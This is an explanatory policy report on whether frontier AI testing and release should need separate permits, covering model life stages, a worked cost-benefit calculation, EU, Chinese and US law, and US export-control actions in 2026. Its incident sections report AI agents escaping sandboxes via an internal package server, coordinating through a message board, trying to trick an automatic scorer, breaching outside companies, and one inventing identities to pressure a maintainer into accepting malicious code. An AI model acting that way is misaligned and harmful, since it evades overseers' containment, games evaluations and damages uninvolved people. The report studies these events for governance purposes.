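# Separating permission to test frontier AI systems from permission to release them

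## What is the difference between permission to test and permission to release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability testing means running such a model on tasks designed to show what it can do, including dangerous things such as attacking computer networks. Release means making the model available outside its developer, through a product, a paid interface or a download of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A testing-only permit would be official permission to run specified tests on a specified model, but not to release it. A release approval would be official permission to release the model.

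Other fields of law often separate permission to test from permission to release. A company can hold a licence to search for a mineral deposit without the right to mine it, and a plant breeder can grow a genetically modified crop in a trial plot without the right to sell the seed. Whether the same separation can work for AI depends on what happens to a model between its training and its release, because a model can do useful work or cause damage well before the public can use it.

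### The stages of a model's life

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) documents most of the stages for a single model. Anthropic now has later models, up to Claude Mythos 5.2, but the older model's history is still easier to follow.

Anthropic first trained the model on a mix of web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. It saved snapshots of the model at different points in training and kept a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. "The model" was therefore several versions with different abilities and safeguards, which matters to anyone drafting a permit that has to name one. At this stage only the developer's staff can use the model. The obvious danger is theft, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing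 catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that training a powerful model with aims its makers did not intend could lead to loss of control. Unless control is lost or someone has taken a copy of the weights, the developer can undo this step by deleting them.

Capability testing gives slightly more people access to the model. Anthropic ran many of the tests itself and also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, which examined it for cyber attack, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The risk at this stage is that the model's actions affect systems outside the test. A tester can stop a run at any time but cannot undo what the model has already done to someone else's computer.

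Internal deployment comes next. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model the developer uses for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, even if outsiders can use the same model. Both definitions centre on a developer using its own model for real work, which it can do before any release or without one. Early signs of strong capabilities in Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal use of an early version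 began on 24 February, six weeks before the date on the System Card.

The possible harms at this stage are less visible than a break-in. Charnock and colleagues list manipulated safety research, exploitable flaws slipped into code, and poisoned training data for the next generation of models. The developer can switch the model off, but any flawed code or poisoned data it has produced stays in the company's systems until someone finds and removes it.

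In April Anthropic moved to a limited preview, giving access to partner organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. It decided against general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. As far as the System Card shows, no outside rule forced that decision, and Anthropic notes that its own safety policy did not require it either. A limited preview exposes the world to whatever partners, or anyone who steals their passwords, choose to do with the model, but the developer can end it by cutting off access.

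Mythos Preview never reached general release, so the example of that stage has to come from a successor. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public and had extra safeguards against dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the US government put both under export controls that barred access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and that general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A developer can evidently withdraw a hosted model, one that runs on servers it controls or rents, from the whole world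 within a day, but it cannot withdraw what users have already made or learned with the model.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Once people have downloaded them, the developer cannot shut the model off, and some of the safeguards no longer apply. Fable 5, for example, depends partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers during a conversation, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) therefore recommends starting with a few users of a hosted version, which the developer can update or retire, and publishing the weights only once the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Staged release can fail. Stability AI tried it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according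 to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### What a capability test is, and who runs it

In the simplest capability test, the model answers a set of questions, for example on laboratory methods, and another AI model marks the answers against an expert's scheme. Other tests are closer to real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must use tools to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. It also describes red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, and uplift studies, which compare people helped by the model with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. The institute expected a light automated round to take one to two weeks from start to report, and the deepest examination to take several weeks.

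The version of a model under test can be more dangerous than the version the developer wants to sell, which complicates any permit. Testers sometimes switch off or break the safeguards because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and they need to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could also retrain the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that access to a model without safety training gives testers an advantage over attackers, but only while the weights stay secure. Testing the safeguards themselves is a separate exercise, done with the safeguards on.

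A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common class of software flaw on one 2024 benchmark. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, without retraining it, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A dangerous result is therefore much firmer evidence than a reassuring one, and the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for tests to certify a system as safe.

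Developers do much of this testing themselves. They also bring in outside specialists. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and that Apollo has access to some models that are not yet public. Governments have their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tested the safeguards on Fable 5. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Companies can also limit what independent evaluators see. This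 matters for a testing permit because an authority that cannot run or check the tests has to rely on the developer's account of the results.

### Licence, notification, voluntary agreement, prohibition

A licence requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority agrees to it. For example, the law firm Steptoe explains that once the government has put a model under export control, a company needs a federal licence to provide the model to a foreign national abroad.

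Under a notification duty, the company may go ahead but must tell the authority. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, comes close to this. It requires developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and, as Charnock and colleagues describe, to submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. The summaries inform the state but give it no say over whether a particular use goes ahead.

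A voluntary agreement depends on the company's consent. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that coverage has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

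A developer cannot apply for permission to do something that is prohibited. In the same order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer without authorisation. A licensing office cannot give a developer permission to do that to a stranger's network, even if the test would be useful.

These definitions are less clear-cut in practice. Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement in the order, the government used export-control law with much the same effect as a licensing requirement. When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved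 customers at the government's request. A company in that position may find it hard to tell such a request from a licence condition.

### Why split a permission in two

A two-stage regime is a law that requires one permission to explore or experiment and another to exploit or sell. Activity under the first permission produces information that is used to decide whether to grant the second. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this arrangement is worth and what its value depends on.

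Suppose an authority sees a one-in-ten chance that a model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 10, releasing a dangerous one does damage of 200, and refusing release yields 0. Release without a test has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the authority should refuse. Now suppose a contained test lowers the payoff by 1 and always exposes a dangerous model. If the authority releases the model only when it passes, the expected value becomes 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

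That gain disappears if the model is released whatever the test result. The value is then −11 − 1 = −12, worse than releasing it untested. The gain also disappears if the test is poor. If it misses half of the dangerous models, releasing everything that passes gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 − 1 = −2. The authority would do better to refuse every model, and would have spent resources on a test that didn't change its decision. The difficulty of establishing upper bounds on capability matters here because AI testers are prone to missing capabilities. The calculation also assumes that testing is harmless. Any damage from the test would have to be subtracted too, and if that damage is large, the case for readily permitting tests weakens.

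### How the two permissions can merge

Testing can become a route to automatic release. The clearest example is tacit approval, a rule that treats an application as granted if the authority does not answer in time. Executive Order 14409 has no such rule because it sets up no approval process, but its 30-day window is somewhat similar. When a developer plans a release, the government gets up to 30 days with the model, but no provision of the order empowers an official to stop the release because of the test results. The window leaves room for perhaps one round of the deepest testing that the AI Security Institute describes. Agencies may have put more into the framework, which they finalised in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not made it public.

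A rule meant to control release can also end up restricting testing. The June export controls barred access by any foreign national, and Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The controls therefore limited which of the developer's staff could work with the model, presumably including those who test it. Legal drafting can have the same effect by accident. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release; some definitions explicitly included internal use. There are good reasons to regulate internal use, but if a statute requires approval before a developer "deploys" a model, and a court reads the word to include running it for tests, the developer needs approval before it can produce the evidence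 that the approval should be based on.

The remaining way is for the model to have effects outside the test, or out of public view, without being released. Its weights can leak, as Stable Diffusion's did. Agents under test can escape and act on other people's systems, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026 when they breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Or the developer can finish its tests and use the model in-house. Stix and colleagues expect in-house use to become more common, because a company that automates its own researchers pulls further ahead of its competitors and may then prefer to keep its best system to itself, possibly for the system's whole working life. A developer that did so would never need to apply for approval to release that system.

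## Why would a test need permission at all?

Most tests would not need permission. A model that answers exam questions about laboratory methods affects nobody outside the test. The case for a permit rests on a smaller group of tests, in which the tester gives an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own, using software tools) a computer, a hacking task and hours to work on it. Between January and July 2026, agents in tests like these attacked companies and tried to deceive people who had nothing to do with the tests. The causes differed, so a permit condition that would have prevented one incident might not have prevented another.

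### A barrier that agents broke

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, on several models with reduced safeguards. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could not reach the internet. It could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, which was connected to the internet.

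According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that server, exchanged messages through it and used it to get online. They then looked for solutions to their exercises in other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also broke into a customer's application on another cloud platform, and later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The agents seem to have done much of this because the exercises were difficult. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

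OpenAI gave transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

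A permit that required isolation from the internet would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox and could have certified it in good faith.

A condition requiring live monitoring looks more promising. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. After studying the incident, OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

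A permit could also have required OpenAI to stop after a containment failure and get approval before restarting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In late May, one internal team saw agents leaving messages and getting online. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the package server. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents were online again. If OpenAI had needed approval to restart, it would have had to explain the outage to an outsider. That requirement might still have failed, because the people leading the July response did not know about the message board and could have reported the outage as a server fault that they had already fixed.

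An agent left the first message on 12 May, during a training run. A permit that covered only tests would not have applied to that run, although it used the same server and had the same weakness.

### A contractor's environment left open

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents across six runs, all in environments built by Irregular, a contractor. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

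In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed.

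In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first review had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

These are the easiest incidents to prevent. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Requiring someone to check for an open connection before each evaluation would probably have prevented them. A signed declaration would not have helped, because neither company knew about the fault and both would have signed. The condition would also have to bind the contractor that built the environment, because the authority would have no direct power over it if the permit named only Anthropic.

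### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for agents to attack, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions outside the exercise, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

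In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on people being vigilant. The evaluation had no live monitoring of its own. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

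A rule against open internet access would have prevented the incident, as would a rule allowing only the connections that the exercise needed. Stronger containment would have made no difference, because no agent broke out of its environment. It is less clear that any authority would have imposed such a rule in July. AISI says that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It also describes the configuration as common practice in the field. An official deciding on a permit would probably have asked AISI, the British government's own expert body, for advice and received the same mistaken judgement. AISI has since tightened its network controls and monitoring.

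A permit could require testers to tell agents to leave real people alone, which AISI had not done, but there is little evidence that such an instruction can be relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the incident as a simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

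Other models respond better to instructions. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Instructions are easy to add and worth requiring, but the main protection has to come from the environment. AISI (2026) now says that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

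### The case against a permit

These incidents are a small part of all testing. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of those runs presumably had no open route to the internet, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk when there is one. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. A permit system would burden thousands of harmless tests to catch a few dangerous ones.

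Testing is also how people discover that a model is dangerous. To judge how hazardous a proposed test is, an authority needs to know how capable the model is, and often it can learn that only from the test itself. Before the summer's incidents, for example, Anthropic's pre-release audits had found no sign of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's, and the company learned of it from the transcripts of evaluations that had gone wrong. AISI likewise describes the conduct it saw as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. A more cautious regime might have prevented the incidents, but it might also have left everyone unaware of the tendency behind them until the models were doing real work.

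Delay makes this worse, because a permit that took a month to obtain would use up the whole 30-day window in the American framework. The developer may already be using the model internally during that month.

A permit requirement would fall hardest on outside researchers, who already work under legal risk. In March 2024 *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argued that AI companies' terms of service discouraged independent safety research, because a researcher who probed a model for dangerous behaviour could lose their account or be sued. The paper asked companies to promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who acted in good faith and followed disclosure rules, or take legal action against them. Companies would have to volunteer these protections, and the law did not provide them instead. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended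 against exempting research on the trustworthiness of generative AI from the ban on circumventing digital locks, because it found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed standard reports of AI flaws and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer. A testing permit could add a further obstacle, since research that now breaches a company's terms would, without a permit, also breach a statute.

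Even the AISI tests frontier models through voluntary agreements with developers. A company that disliked the paperwork, or feared what a test might show, could cite the permit requirement as a reason to decline.

If testing required permission, developers might do less of their own testing, or run the same exercises and call them training. They might also search less thoroughly for past mistakes. Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusions, so the public knows about them mainly because the company searched its own records, in what it described as a blameless review, and published the result. Some companies would prefer not to search if they could lose their licence to test by admitting what they found.

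How much lost testing would be too much depends on what happens to an untested model. In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, an accurate test was worth 8, refusing release was worth 0 and releasing an untested model was worth −11. Suppose the average test also does 2 units of expected damage to outsiders, and permit conditions cut this to 0.4. A test is then worth 6 without the permit and 7.6 with it.

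If developers may not release untested models, each test that the permit deters yields 0 instead of 7.6, so the permit is worth having as long as it deters fewer than about 21% of tests (1.6 ÷ 7.6). If developers can release untested models, each deterred test yields −11, a loss of 18.6, and the permit does more harm than good once it deters more than about 9% of tests (1.6 ÷ 18.6). The permit is therefore much riskier in a country that has no control over release. This is a serious objection to licensing tests before regulating release, and it gives some support to the legislators who have written testing exemptions into their bills.

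### Asking for less

Much of the objection depends on every test needing its own application. A law could lighten the burden by exempting tests that cannot do much harm. In all the incidents, the agent could run code, had an offensive task, ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and worked for a long time without supervision. Anthropic's seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. A law could require a permit only for tests that combine all these features. Question-and-answer tests would then be exempt, as would most academic work on released models with their safeguards on, which is the work the safe-harbour proposal was meant to protect.

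The exemption would need regular revision. AISI considered its July exercise routine, and Anthropic concedes that a range can look low-risk because its targets are fictional. A list of harmless tests written for last year's models could easily have included both.

For the tests that remain, an authority could issue a class permit, which sets conditions in advance and lets anyone who meets them go ahead. Approving each of AISI's 122 runs separately would have been pointless, since they shared one design and one flaw. Anthropic has already written something close to a class permit for its own partners. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, then resumed them under practices that it asked every tester working with reduced cyber safeguards to accept. Testers should keep the environment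 off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should let the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real runs begin, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. A live monitor should end any run that leaves its stated scope. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes wrong.

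These practices respond well to what went wrong. The check for a solution, for instance, addresses the impossible exercises that preceded OpenAI's breach and the faulty prompts in some of AISI's runs. The practices also show that testers can work under conditions without stopping for long. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed the external ones by the end of August. But a developer that sets the terms for testing its own product can use them to keep out a tester it dislikes. A public class permit would at least let someone with no stake in the result set the terms. It could also give researchers who comply the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues had asked companies to offer voluntarily.

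The third option is to license the facility for dangerous tests, with an inspector examining its sandbox, network and monitoring once and then at intervals. The Anthropic incidents are the best argument for this. All four arose in one contractor's environments, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. An inspector who found the open connection at Irregular could have protected every developer that used the same environment. Inspection could also cover ordinary security. Someone stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March, and attackers probed its systems in May, though METR believes they got no sensitive information either time.

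A facility licence would have done less about OpenAI, whose sandbox might well have passed inspection. To help there, the licence would have had to require the company to report any breach promptly and keep the facility shut until someone outside the company agreed to a restart. The penalty for a breach that a company reports would have to be much lighter than for one it hides, so that companies keep searching their own records. The licence would also have to cover training runs on the same machines, because otherwise it would not have covered the first escape in May. It would have to apply to government testers too, with an inspector from a different body. AISI plans to have METR review its July incident, but AISI chose METR itself, and the two are still agreeing what the review will cover.

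## How do AI laws and governments now treat testing and release?

The main AI laws of the European Union, China and the United States do not require a licence for a capability test that a developer runs on its own isolated computers. Most of their duties begin when someone outside the company can use the model. However, the EU requires approval for some trials on members of the public, and a few American states ask developers to report the risks of using their own models internally. In the summer of 2026 the US government went beyond its written rules by holding back releases by two companies. No federal statute requires approval to release an AI model.

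### Laws that begin at release

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not cover research, testing or development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service (Article 2(8)). Other EU law still applies, so a test that uses personal data must comply with data protection rules. But a developer in Paris can have an unreleased model write attack programs on an isolated computer without asking anyone's permission.

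The EU AI Act requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests) and reduce the risks it finds. The Commission can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but the developer does not need approval to release it.

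The Act is less clear about internal deployment. According to its recitals, which guide its interpretation, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write code for its next commercial model could argue either way about whether that use is essential.

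China draws a similar line. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so testing and internal deployment are both exempt.

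Laws like these would have had little effect on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never intended to release the research model responsible for most of it, so duties that begin at release might never have applied to it. Computer crime law would still have applied, but only after the harm had occurred.

### Europe's permit for trials on the public

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. For example, a company might test a CV-screening system on real job applicants.

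Article 60 sets out how a company gets permission for such a trial. Under its 2024 wording, providers can seek permission to test the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and border control. The provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve both the plan and the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider can treat the test as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The trial may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.

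The other conditions protect the people in the trial. Under Article 61, they must give informed consent after being told the test's purpose and duration, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified staff must oversee the trial, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and either fix the problem at once or suspend the test. The provider is also liable for any damage.

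A trial that meets these conditions does not count as placing the system on the market. Europe therefore already has a test permit that does not include permission to sell. A provider that completes a six-month trial with good results must still meet all the requirements for high-risk systems before it can market the product.

The permit would not help much with the tests described in the previous section. A hacking evaluation of a frontier model is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the model's developer could not apply under Article 60. The conditions would not fit either, because they assume that the provider knows whom the test will affect. If an AI agent attacks a stranger's server, the stranger has not consented, and nobody can reverse the theft of data. It is unclear whether the exclusion for testing would still cover a test in which the tester deliberately gave such an agent open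 internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July.

Article 57 offers a more flexible route through regulatory sandboxes, in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of an innovative system for a limited time. (These are legal programmes, not the isolated computers that testers also call sandboxes.) The company and the authority agree a plan, which can include real-world testing. The authority can suspend the work if it finds significant risks that nobody can mitigate. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines. At the end, the authority writes an exit report. Taking part in a sandbox gives the company no right to release its product, but regulators must take the report positively into account when the company later seeks to show that the product complies with the Act.

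The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package that took effect in July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had originally also proposed opening real-world testing to more regulated products, such as cars, and creating an EU-level sandbox. Neither proposal was aimed at dangerous-capability tests of frontier models.

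### Internal use in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 separates testing from release in its definition of "deploy". Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment unless the main purpose is for the third party to develop or evaluate it. An outside tester can therefore examine an unreleased model without triggering the duties that come with deployment. This avoids a drafting problem that Stix and colleagues found in many other texts, where rules about deployment could also apply to tests.

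SB 53 deals with internal use separately. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company decides whether to use a model extensively in-house, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. The company then reports what it found to the state in the quarterly summaries described earlier. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to check their claims.

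New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 build on California's approach and also rely mainly on the developer's own account of the risks of internal use. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval to test a model, use it internally or release it.

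Congress may override these laws before they have had much effect. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. As DLA Piper explains, the draft defined development as everything a developer does before deployment. Under that definition, states could not have regulated testing or internal use before release, the stages at which the July incidents happened.

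### Washington's voluntary tests

The US federal government began with tests that had no formal link to release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by the time the last three companies signed. Developers also supplied versions with reduced safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. They are voluntary, so CAISI can tell a developer what it found but cannot use them to stop a release.

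Some officials wanted more than this. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, members of the administration had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before they go on sale. Both the May draft of the order and the version Trump signed on 2 June ruled out that kind of oversight.

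The 30 days of government access in the signed order were a compromise. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also gave the Commerce Secretary a role in the consultations.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, runs classified benchmarks and that the government manages the review period before release. Secret benchmarks are defensible for cyber weapons, since attackers could learn from a published test what to look for and developers could learn what to train for. But a company cannot easily predict how its model will do on secret benchmarks, and the public cannot judge whether the government applies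 them evenly.

In the order's first real test, ten days later, the government used export controls instead. The controls, imposed on 12 June, took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic had released Fable 5 without needing permission, but the government made the model's return on 1 July depend on a review, reversing the usual sequence of review before release.

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had shared information about who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that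 the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the broad launch "the green light".

The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). A White House official said the agencies had finished it on time. The framework provides for cybersecurity assessments before release, and the official said talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House did not publish the framework's text.

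### Request or licence?

The administration describes all of this as voluntary, since the government invites developers to submit models for testing and they can decline. The wording of the order gives this account some support. Its denial of a licensing requirement applies only to what that section of the order authorises. It does not limit the government's existing powers under export-control law, so the action against Anthropic did not breach it. OpenAI agreed to a request.

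The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disagrees. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one, because the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. It also says that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI would have had them in mind when it received its own request two weeks later.

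The think tank accepts that government should have some power over dangerous models. It says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. But it worries that an unpublished system, with no set procedure for challenging a decision, invites favouritism. An administration could approve a friendly company's model and delay a rival's, or treat one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other. These examples are hypothetical, but the worry about retaliation has some basis, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk.

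The critics have the stronger case on GPT-5.6, because a company that gives up its launch plan at the government's request, shares information about its first customers and waits for approval is behaving much like a licence applicant. Whether a settled system exists is less certain. The evidence is two cases within four weeks, and the claim that OpenAI complied out of fear is an inference, though a reasonable one.

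In both cases, permission to test and permission to release were not kept separate. With tacit approval, a test can lead to a release that nobody really decided on. Here, an official examination instead became an unwritten condition of release. This could damage voluntary testing, because a developer that lets the government examine a model early now risks having its product delayed by the results, under criteria it may not know. It might share less, or share it later. Outsiders also cannot tell which versions and safeguards Commerce examined before it cleared Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, or what would have led it to refuse.

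### Bills before Congress

Congress had not settled any of this by the beginning of December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what their AI legislation will look like. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

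The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July after splitting up their June draft. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November committee hearing (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

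Four other proposals are in circulation in the House or have reached members of Congress in draft:

- Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk describes its terms.
- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, are behind the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu wants it passed before January, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.
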